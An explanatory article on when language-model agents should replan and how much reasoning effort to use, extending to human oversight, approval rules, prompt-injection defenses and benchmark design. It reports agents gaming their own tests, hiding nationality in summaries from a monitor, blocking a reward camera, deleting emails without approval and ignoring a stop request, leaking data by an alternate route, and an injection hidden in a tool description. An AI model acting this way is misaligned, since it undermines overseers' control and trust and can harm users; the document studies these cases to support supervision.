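Many language-model agents work in environments that change little or not at all while they plan. A turn-based game stays still until the agent moves, and most web pages change little while it decides what to click. These agents don't face the time pressure that made slow models fail in real-time games. But every token of planning still uses compute, and too much planning can make their choices worse.

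### How these agents plan

Suppose an agent has to find a hotel with parking for under $150. It can reason briefly before each click, as ReAct agents do. It can write out a whole plan first, such as filtering by price, filtering by parking, sorting by rating, and opening the top result. Or it can follow such a plan over many steps and rewrite it only when necessary, for example when it finds that the site has no parking filter.

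Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that changes how much they reason before each response. This setting controls search effort, which is separate from commitment length, the number of steps between rewrites of the plan.

### When a new plan is worth its tokens

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's behavior into three policies. At each step, a decision policy chooses whether to write a new plan, a planning policy writes it if needed, and an acting policy picks the next action based on the current plan. One language model serves as all three policies. It starts its response with a special marker if it is going to plan, and otherwise outputs only an action and keeps the old plan.

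The benefit of planning is the expected improvement from switching plans:

*A* = E[*V*(*c*, *p′*) − *V*(*c*, *p*)]

Here *c* is what the agent has observed and done so far, *p* is its existing plan, *p′* is the new plan it would write, and *V* is the expected future reward. The agent should plan when *A* is greater than the total cost:

*C* = *C*_tokens + *C*_latency + *C*_noise

*C*_tokens is proportional to the length of the plan. *C*_latency is the harm from delay, which is about zero in a game that waits for the agent to act. *C*_noise is the harm from changing plans too often, and equals *k* · *f* · (1 − *Q*), where *k* is a constant, *f* is how often the agent plans and *Q* is the average quality of its plans. If *k* is 1 and *Q* is 0.6, *C*_noise is 0.4 when the agent plans at every step and 0.1 when it plans every four steps.

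In the standard account of the value of computation, useless thinking wastes only the time and resources it takes. The noise term adds the risk that an agent with mediocre plans will keep dropping one half-finished plan for another. Paglieri and colleagues don't measure *k* or *Q*, and their agent never calculates *A*. They expect training to teach the agent roughly the right behavior.

Replanning usually helps more as the current plan gets older. Detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones. A plan to look for iron stays usable through more unexpected changes than a plan to take ten particular steps, but it gives less guidance.

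### Planning always, never and sometimes

Paglieri and colleagues used two environments, both described to the agent in text. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and can unlock 22 achievements. In Partially Observable Graph Search, the agent moves through a network toward a target and sees only the nearby connections.

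The first test used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, without further training. In Crafter, the average reward was 0.343 when the agent never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used about 38,800 tokens per run, more than three times as many as planning every four steps, but earned barely more reward than never planning. In the network, the agent that planned at every step also turned back most often, which fits the idea that it kept changing its plan.

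The best planning interval varied with the model and the task. A smaller Llama model did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the network with no plan or about one plan at the start than with frequent plans. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the plan marker with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning. These results are a good reason to test several intervals, but they don't support any particular one.

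Telling the models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably. They tended to plan either always or never.

### Training an agent to choose

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70-billion-parameter model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps and wrote plans in 16 styles. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other versions on the same actions without the plans, and skipped the imitation stage in some runs.

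| Training | Reward, never plans | Reward, chooses when to plan | Tokens, never plans | Tokens, chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 | 992 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 | 505 | 10,819 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 | 878 | 1,714 |

Without the imitation stage, the option to plan made the agent worse. With both stages, the small model scored slightly higher than the untrained large model's best result and used 85 percent fewer tokens. That comparison favors the small model because it had practiced in Crafter. The agent learned when to plan from only one game, so it might choose badly in another.

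Paglieri and colleagues had first tried penalizing frequent planning, long responses and invalid actions, but the agents often stopped planning altogether, so they dropped the penalties. In a later test, a small penalty for each token of planning made plans rarer and shorter but hardly changed the score. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent comes to do much of its planning as part of choosing actions. If so, written plans help partly because the model learns from using them, and it may need fewer later.

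The trained agent's timing was still far from perfect. As judged by another language model, it completed 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41 percent for a good reason, such as a new threat or a lack of food. It did neither with the remaining plans, about two in five.

People could also steer the agent by writing its plans. With human plans, it completed Crafter by collecting a diamond, which no agent had managed alone. It followed these plans more reliably than the versions without reinforcement learning did. But the winning game took about 20 attempts, and the evidence consists of selected examples, so it shows that steering can work but not how often.

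### Rewarding only useful reasoning

Another approach is to put the value of computation directly into the training reward. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, score a chain of reasoning *z* about a question *x* with correct answer *y* as

*R* = ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − ln *P*(*y* | *x*) − *k* · *l*(*z*)

*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after the reasoning, *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability without it, *l*(*z*) is the number of reasoning tokens, and *k* is the penalty per token.

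For example, suppose *k* is 0.01 and reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 10 to 90 percent. The gain is ln 9, or about 2.2, so a chain of 100 tokens has a reward of 1.2, and a chain of 300 tokens with the same gain has a reward of −0.8. If reasoning instead raises the probability from 90 to 95 percent, the reward is negative for any chain longer than about five tokens.

In each round of training, the model writes four chains of reasoning for each question. The method keeps those that score above the average for that question and trains the original model on them. After five rounds, De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning that leads to the correct answer, however long. On questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic, their two models used 23 and 32 percent fewer tokens than with STaR, with slightly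 higher average accuracy. They used 35 and 42 percent fewer tokens than models that had only seen worked examples in the prompt.

It is less clear whether the models learned when to reason. The smaller model used half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones, a much bigger difference than with STaR. The larger model used 36 percent fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, the same as with STaR, so it seems to have learned to reason less about everything. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test agents, and they note that the reward for agents would have to include the cost of using tools.

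If an agent thinks too little at one step, the resulting mistake can spoil all the later ones. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) address this in *ARES* with a small separate model that picks low, medium or high effort before each step. To train it, they took successful runs at high effort and found the lowest effort that reliably reproduced each action. They then added reinforcement learning on whole tasks, because training on separate steps doesn't teach the model to recover from earlier mistakes.

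On a test of customer-service-style tool use, the method used 52.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens than constant high effort, and success rose slightly. Constant low effort reduced one agent's performance by nearly 20 percent. So the method saved most of these tokens on steps that needed little thought, such as opening a known web address.

### Replanning after exploring a website

If a model plans badly because it doesn't yet know the environment, thinking more before acting helps little. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested this on 104 tasks on live websites, using GPT-5 nano as the main model. The agent wrote a list of subgoals, tried to carry out each one, and made a new plan if a subgoal failed repeatedly. It could replan only once, either continuing from its last success or starting again.

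The researchers compared the agent's plans with ones based on expert annotations. Before replanning, the agent's plans contained exact matches for 60.6 percent of the human steps when written in ordinary language and 67.7 percent when written in PDDL, a formal planning notation. After replanning, these figures fell to 56.1 and 59.0 percent, but the agent completed more of its subgoals and succeeded on more tasks. By then it had seen which buttons and pages the site had, so it could write a plan that was less like the human one but easier to carry out.

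The lower match with human plans may also have a simpler cause. The agent was told to list only the remaining steps if it judged its old plan salvageable, so a revised plan could omit steps the agent had already completed. This would explain why the share of missing steps rose from 2 to 14.5 percent for plans in PDDL, but the share didn't rise for plans in ordinary language. Similarity to a human plan is also a poor measure of whether a plan will work. Some of the improvement in success may come from having more attempts.

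Better plans could solve only part of the problem. Even with human plans, the agent succeeded on 36.4 percent of tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash had more trouble carrying out its plans and gained very little from replanning. All three models in the study were small and inexpensive, so stronger ones may have a different main weakness.

### Thinking instead of looking

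An agent can also reason at length about what a program or website would do when it could just try it. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, found three forms of this in agents that fix software. Some agents kept planning without acting. Some issued several actions that depended on one another without waiting for the results. Others gave up, or declared the task finished, based on what they predicted rather than what they had observed.

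A language model scored each run from 0 to 10 for these behaviors without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Models with higher average scores fixed fewer problems. This is only a correlation, and the causation could be reversed, since an agent that keeps failing may resort to speculation.

Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean mainly a failure to check reasoning against the environment, and too little reasoning can make it worse. OpenAI's o1 had a worse average overthinking score at low effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), and it fixed 21 percent of the problems at low effort, compared with 29 percent at high effort. The scores therefore don't show that using more tokens is harmful.

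Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared thought and interaction more directly. They tested an agent using the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 62 web tasks. Whenever the agent announced that it had finished, they asked it to check again, which let it take more actions. This raised its success rate from about 23 percent to at least 28. Spending a similar number of tokens on longer reasoning at each step, or on choosing among several proposed actions, raised it by less than three percentage points. Further actions may give the agent new information, which extra reasoning can't do.

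More interaction helped only up to a point. Asking the agent repeatedly to check its answer could lead it to abandon a correct one. In a larger experiment, Shen and colleagues trained agents with different limits on the number of steps per task. On 427 tasks on public websites, the untrained model succeeded 55.8 percent of the time. Training with a limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1 percent, but a limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2 percent because the agent learned to explore aimlessly. Raising the limit gradually from 10 to 30 gave the best result, 64.8 percent. Even this agent sometimes thought too little. When a task required a software project from 2022, it noted that the project it had found was from 2021 and submitted it anyway.

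### Do these findings hold for current models?

The agents in those two studies are now old. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on mathematics, science questions, computer terminal tasks and software repair.

Agents often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on the terminal tasks, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved before. But each agent attempted each task only once per effort level, and in a follow-up with four attempts, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. They are therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning damages an agent's work.

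The evidence of waste is much stronger. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, raising the effort from low to extra-high increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and each call had to process a longer history. In the most extreme case, the highest effort cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

Less reasoning is not always cheaper. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls on tasks that took 5.4 calls at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, found that high effort raised one model's score from 59.5 to 74 percent but lowered another's from 15.5 to 8 percent. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that more reasoning helped both of the agents it tested at several effort levels, and that low effort could use the most tokens per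 solved task. GPT-6 Astra also did better at higher effort on games without time pressure, which suggests that more effort still helps when the environment does not change while the agent reasons.

The older warning therefore holds in a weaker form. More reasoning no longer seems to make strong agents neglect their environment, since higher effort now often brings more tool calls and more checking. But the extra checking may not help. In one terminal task, an agent at maximum effort checked more and still failed, because it rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. The experiment comparing thought with interaction should also be repeated, because Sun and colleagues did not hold the number of tokens equal, and GPT-5.6-luna's results show that a little thought can save a lot of interaction.

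### Choosing effort and replanning interval

Logs of an agent's runs often reveal which way its settings are wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy to test |
|---|---|---|
| The plan keeps changing although nothing relevant has changed | Too much replanning | A longer interval |
| The agent relies on an assumption that it never checked, or that a newer observation contradicts | Too much thought between observations | Look first, then plan; send fewer actions at once |
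| The agent takes the first acceptable option or forgets a requirement | Too little planning | Higher effort, or a written plan at the start |
| The agent repeats a failed action or moves in a loop | Too little replanning, or poor execution | Replan after a repeated failure |

Agents that never planned also turned back often in the network experiment, so looping can be a sign of too little replanning as well as too much. An agent is probably replanning too much if its plan changed each time it turned back, and too little if it had no plan or kept the same one.

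A team can then choose the settings for a particular deployment as follows:

1. Collect realistic tasks that the agent sometimes fails, with a way to check the results that doesn't rely on the agent's own opinion. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had identical scores at five effort levels on two tasks, but only because it already had full marks at the default level.
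2. Give the agent good human-written plans for some of the tasks. If it still fails, work on how it carries out actions before adjusting how it plans.
3. Run each effort level several times with the same replanning interval. Compare success, and the total cost per solved task including all tool calls. The cost of a single response can mislead.
4. Choose the lowest effort that is good enough. If retrying is safe and the check is reliable, start at low effort and raise it only after a failure. Sun and colleagues found that this matched or beat constant top effort for every model and benchmark, though it had the advantage of extra attempts. Before an action that the agent can't undo, such as a payment, use higher effort from the start.
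5. At the chosen effort, compare planning once at the start with replanning every 16, 8 and 4 steps and at every step. Include a comparison with equal total computing. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, a simulated robot that replanned every four steps did about as well as one that replanned at every step, once each of its plans received four times as much search.
6. Keep any triggers for replanning narrow. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, an agent that replanned whenever its partner finished a skill or picked up a relevant item did so 169 times per episode, for about the same reward as the version that replanned only when surprised.
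7. If simple triggers aren't enough, train the agent to choose for itself. Start with examples that mix planning and acting, and make sure that any penalty on tokens doesn't stop the agent from planning altogether.
8. Repeat the tests after changing the model or the tools, because a setting that helps one model may harm another.

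## Keeping a replanning agent predictable and supervised

The settings that help an agent succeed also affect the people who must foresee and approve what it does. Suppose an agent plans a week-long business trip, and a manager approves the itinerary before the agent books anything. The airline then cancels a flight, and the agent responds by changing the flight, the hotel and two of the meetings. Even if the new plan is excellent, the manager has approved only part of it.

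### What each setting does to a supervisor

A longer plan gives the manager more to read, but it also shows where the early steps lead. In a plan for the whole week, the manager can see that Monday's cheap flight arrives too late for Tuesday's first meeting. If the agent plans only one booking ahead, the plan won't show that conflict.

More search effort can make a plan better but harder to judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took one of its moves for a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. A supervisor who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it.

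Commitment length, or how long an agent keeps to a plan, doesn't determine how often a person checks that plan. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. An agent can revise its plan many times in 45 minutes without showing anyone, so frequent replanning gives a supervisor more control only if the supervisor takes part in it.

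### The case for a long plan that the agent follows

A person can read a written plan before the agent acts, object to parts of it, and later compare it with what the agent did, all without understanding the agent's reasoning. A simple program can also stop the agent at the first action that isn't on the approved list of steps. When the plan stays stable, the agent needs less computation and its supervisor has less to review.

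*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the agent starts work only after the user accepts it. The designers hypothesize that this joint planning helps because users will add knowledge that the agent lacks and will sometimes plan better than it does. They also expect users to need less close monitoring afterward, partly because the system can show how many steps of the plan are complete.

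People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take an individual action. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they use plan reviews to steer the agent and approve individual actions with little thought.

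### The case for short plans and frequent checks

An agent that follows an approved plan exactly is predictable, but it may end up doing something the manager no longer wants. Suppose that each day brings a 10 percent chance of news that would change the manager's mind about the trip. After seven days, the probability that the approval still reflects what the manager wants is 0.9 to the power 7, or about 48 percent. If the manager reviews the plan every day, this probability never falls below 90 percent.

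A short horizon can also leave less room for long strategies that nobody has reviewed. But frequent checks can miss a harmful strategy if each step looks harmless by itself. For example, an agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones first and careless code afterward, and a reviewer who sees one step at a time may approve both. The checks work better if the agent has no incentive to prepare for later steps in ways the reviewer can't see.

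### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Farquhar and colleagues designed a training method to remove that incentive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), counts only

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but training encourages this only where the overseer can see the point of it. MONA therefore limits how far ahead training looks, not how many steps the agent's plans contain.

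Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones, although both versions received the same reward for each step.

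In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

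The third setting is the most relevant to planning depth. An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The longer the horizon used in training, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. But when the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer training horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate estimates, at some horizon it still did well without cheating.

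Jiang and colleagues, who studied agents with inaccurate models, gave a different reason for a short horizon. The agent that blocked the camera predicted the results of its actions correctly, but its reward was wrong. Better predictions would only have helped it exploit the error.

An agent trained with this method earns less of the reward that its developers measure, and it probably wouldn't discover a move like AlphaGo's, because the overseer wouldn't see the move's value in advance. It can still cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that returns the answers a test expects. The original problem can also return if the overseer judges actions by their results. In the loan task, the hidden signals reappeared when approval depended on how a fixed copy of the model finished the task.

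In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They proposed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They tested it only in environments that did not change on their own. In a volatile environment, the overseer's expectations could become outdated, and MONA by design excludes the results that would reveal this.

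### How replanning uses up an approval

A person who approves an agent's plan, long or short, approves only one version of it. Each time the agent replans, that approval covers less of what the agent will do. An agent with a long plan is predictable only until the plan fails, and an agent that checks often will find more reasons to revise its plan.

The travel benchmark by Yuan and colleagues gives an idea of the workload. Suppose a trip suffers five disruptions and the agent revises the plan after each. Using Tewari's rounded figures from the benchmark, the manager has to approve this many changes to the itinerary:

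| | Slots changed per revision | Slots changed in five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 6–9 | 30–45 |
| Repair | 1–2 | 5–10 |

At 30 seconds per change, the manager would spend about 15 to 23 minutes on the replanned trip and 2.5 to 5 minutes on the repaired one. The higher figures come from trips with two or three disruptions at once, so the lower ones are the better guide when disruptions arrive one at a time. The totals count a slot each time it changes, because the manager has to approve each new version.

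Replanning also replaces the originally approved plan faster than repair does. Fox and colleagues found that replanning changed 66 percent of actions and repair changed 8.9 percent. If each revision changed a random selection of actions at those rates, less than 1 percent of the original plan would remain after five replans, compared with 63 percent after five repairs. More would remain if the same few actions kept changing.

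Even an unchanged item may need another look. For example, the manager may have approved a hotel because it was next to Wednesday's meeting, which the agent has since moved across town. A list of changed slots would not include the hotel.

### How well people review plans

Plan approval protects people only if they can recognize a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The participants supervised the agent on six simulated tasks, including a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, correct its actions as it carried out the plan, do both, or do neither.

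Three of the six plans had flaws. Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result, and between 81 and 97 percent trusted each sound one, so their trust was almost no help in telling which plans would work.

Editing helped with one flawed plan but made the three sound ones worse. The flawed plan was for a task with two currency exchanges, which the agent had put into one step and would carry out only one of. Editing this plan raised the success rate from zero to only 10 to 13 percent. Editing the sound plans lowered their average quality scores from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and success at setting an alarm fell from about 92 to 79 percent.

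Correcting the agent during execution clearly improved the results in only one task, the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who hadn't edited the plan, the success rate rose from 6 to 23 percent. Taking part in planning made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating.

These results probably understate what a good reviewer can do. The participants were online workers supervising someone else's imaginary tasks, and the flaw in the currency plan broke a formatting rule they had just learned. A manager who knows the travelers and the budget should notice more. But current agents write more convincing plans than GPT-3.5 did, so their remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

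Expertise doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of an AI agent. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent favored. The analysts didn't know this, and they chose the favored option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

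Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to agree. But the result shows that an approval may add little when the agent that proposes a plan also argues for it, and a replanning agent can do so after every disruption.

### Which changes should need fresh approval

The strictest rule is for the agent to ask for approval again at every change, but this fails because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline within sessions suggests that a manager with 45 changes to approve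 might also become less careful.

Asking about everything also takes time, and the world keeps changing while the agent waits. If the manager takes two hours to approve a new flight, the last seat may be gone, and the agent will have to replan and ask again. Many users avoid at least some of these interruptions. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had switched off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for commands at least once.

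A second rule is to ask the manager only when the plan distance between the new plan and the old one exceeds a set limit. If the limit is five slots, every full replan of the trip triggers a review, but no single repair does. Five repairs could then change ten slots without the manager seeing any of them. Measuring the distance from the last approved plan, instead of the previous version, prevents this drift.

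But plan distance doesn't measure how much a change matters. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. This repair changed only one step, well under any sensible limit, but it would have leaked company data if an automatic check hadn't stopped it.

That check applies a third rule, which is to ask only about actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the area the user has authorized. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks the risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to asking about each action. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown the testers.

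Results from real use are similar, though less reliable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic checks. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the automatic mode, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

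The third rule interrupts people much less often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions in early 2026 were irreversible, though the share would be higher for a travel agent that buys tickets. The rule fails when the classifier misjudges an action. It also fails when actions that are reversible individually cause a problem together. For example, an agent could replace one refundable booking after another until the trip no longer serves its purpose. A reversible action may also become irreversible later, as when a hotel booking can be cancelled for free only until 6 p.m.

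The second and third rules each cover some cases the other misses. The manager could set a budget, dates and a list of permitted companies, and the agent would ask before any action that breaks these limits or can't be undone. It would also show the manager all the changes once five slots differ from the last approved plan. With five disruptions, the manager would do one grouped review if the agent repairs its plan, and five reviews if it replans each time. Supervision therefore makes repair more valuable, which Tewari's theory represents with a penalty on plan distance.

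Whatever the rule, a separate program should enforce it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval. The agent did this for weeks on a small test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, it began deleting emails without waiting, apparently because the software lost the instruction when it condensed a large amount of text. The article also reports that in tests by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of runs.

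### Watching and interrupting

People can also let an agent proceed and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code users move toward this approach as they gain experience. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

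Anthropic interprets this as users actively monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. On Anthropic's public API, human involvement of any kind accompanied 67 percent of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest.

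The agent can also decide when to involve a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions direct the supervisor's attention to the parts of the plan that are still undecided. But the agent has to notice that there is a choice to offer, and agents often miss changes that should make them reconsider.

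Interrupting an agent works only if the person notices the problem in time and has a way to stop it. Yue used a phone to tell the agent to stop, but it continued, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting it. By then it had deleted some emails.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Security is another reason to commit to a plan. Agents often read text written by strangers, such as emails and web pages. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text, such as telling the agent to forward the user's private messages. If the agent fixed its sequence of actions before reading the text, the hidden instructions can't add an action. Suppose the travel agent plans to look up three hotels and book the cheapest. A dishonest hotel could still win the booking by lying about its price, but it couldn't make the agent send an email.

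The same barrier also stops the agent from acting on real news. If an agent with a fixed plan reads on a hotel's page that the building has closed after a flood, it can't look for a fourth hotel. In a volatile environment, this can lead to frequent failures. Honda and colleagues' robot failed on most of its trips when it never replanned.

A designer can reduce this drawback by adding branches to the plan in advance, such as booking the second-cheapest hotel if the cheapest is full. Outside text can then affect which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. For changes that no branch covers, the agent can ask the user to approve a new plan. It can also replan using only a small, fixed set of facts, such as whether a flight is on time, without passing any free text to the planner. An attacker may still be able to falsify those facts.

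Fixing the plan early does not protect an agent from malicious text it reads before planning. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. In the paper's example, the description of an account-backup tool includes an instruction to email the user's account information to an attacker before transferring money. The agent may add that email to its plan even if it never uses the backup tool. Fixing the plan would then keep the malicious step in place, and a user might approve it, mistaking it for a security measure.

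Shi and colleagues' defense uses replanning. Before each action, it checks whether the action fits the user's request and whether its details come from the request or from earlier results. If either check fails, it separates the affected tool from the others and has the agent plan again with each group alone, so that descriptions in one group can't influence how the agent uses tools in the other. In their tests, this reduced successful attacks to a negligible level, while many still succeeded against five existing defenses. It used 1.5 times as many tokens as an agent with no defense.

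Some recent models also resist injected instructions well without a fixed plan. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checks, and 0.09 percent succeeded on average without them. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 5.8 percent of the time with automatic review and 19 percent without it. The attackers had developed their methods on an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the newer ones might do better.

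When a model resists such attacks this well, a completely fixed plan may do more harm than good for everyday work in a changing environment. A fixed plan is easier to justify for payments and private data, where a single successful attack can cause a large and permanent loss. An agent can also fix only those parts of its plan. The travel agent could choose another hotel after a flood, but would have to ask the manager before changing who receives the money.

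## Testing whether an agent plans to the right depth

An agent plans to the right depth if it would do worse by increasing or decreasing its planning horizon, its amount of search, or the time it commits to a plan. The best settings depend on how quickly the environment changes, so one score in one environment can't show whether an agent chose well. A tester has to vary the volatility and compare the agent with others that plan more and less.

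### Why the clock must run and the world must change

If a test pauses the environment while an agent thinks, the agent that thinks longest usually looks best because its thinking uses up no time. Committing to a long plan also carries little risk if the environment never changes on its own.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) shows that more reasoning can make an agent less successful when timing matters. The researchers tested GPT-5 on simulated phone tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. On tasks that required many steps but had no tight deadline, its success rate rose with effort from 32 to 53 to 69 percent. On tasks with precise timing, it fell from 5 to 2 to 0 percent. When the researchers removed the delay caused by the model's reasoning, GPT-5 at high effort succeeded on 34 percent of the timed tasks, which suggests that it had failed those tasks because it reasoned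 too slowly.

The effects of thinking time and outside change are easiest to separate with four conditions. Suppose a tester measures how often the delivery robot arrives by its deadline, with these invented results:

| | Clock stops while the robot plans | Clock runs while the robot plans |
|---|---|---|
| Doors never change | 90% | 85% |
| Doors open and close | 75% | 50% |

Doors that change lower the success rate by 15 percentage points on their own, and planning time alone lowers it by five. Together they lower it by 40, so the remaining 20 points come from combining them, for example when a door closes while the robot is planning a route through it. The 50 percent figure is closest to real use, but by itself it can't show whether the robot plans for too long or follows its plans for too long.

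### A test procedure

1. Write a schedule of outside changes for each task before any agent runs, and use the same schedule for every agent. Include at least three rates of change, one of them zero. If the agent's own actions trigger the changes, different agents will face different worlds.
2. Check that the changes matter. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeave*, turn ordinary tool-use tasks into changing ones. Their strictest check requires that the original solution fails after the change and that an adapted solution passes. They also distinguish changes that the agent hears about, changes it has to discover, and changes it hears about only in part.
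3. Run every task with the clock paused and with the clock running.
4. Give each strategy the same total amount of computing.
5. Include several fixed planning depths, a reactive policy, and a planner that knows all the coming changes. The informed planner gives an upper bound on what any strategy could achieve.
6. Use many tasks and repeat each run.
7. Record stale actions, the replanning rate and plan distance as well as success.

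For live runs, the tester also has to decide whether server speed should count. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) note in *SCLATE* that Gaia2 scores partly reflect how quickly each model's server responds. That is appropriate when choosing a complete system to deploy. A clock that advances with the number of tokens, which Wen and colleagues used in their games, is better for comparing how well models choose their own thinking time. Froger and colleagues pause their clock during outages and then add back a realistic response time, so that a server failure doesn't count as slow thinking.

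### What the planar-pushing study shows about confounding

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, from November 2026, illustrates how a test of replanning can mislead. In a simulation, a round pusher had to move a T-shaped block onto a target within 35 steps. The planner predicted the block's motion with a model learned from data. The researchers trained ten versions of the model and tested each on the same 64 tasks.

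To make a plan, the planner compares a set of candidate push sequences, then generates a new set near the best ones. Each repetition is a search round. These are the average results:

| When it replans | Candidates per round | Search rounds | Successes out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 32 | 2 | 33.7 |
| Every four steps | 32 | 2 | 16.8 |
| Every four steps | 128 | 2 | 23.5 |
| Every four steps | 32 | 8 | 34.2 |

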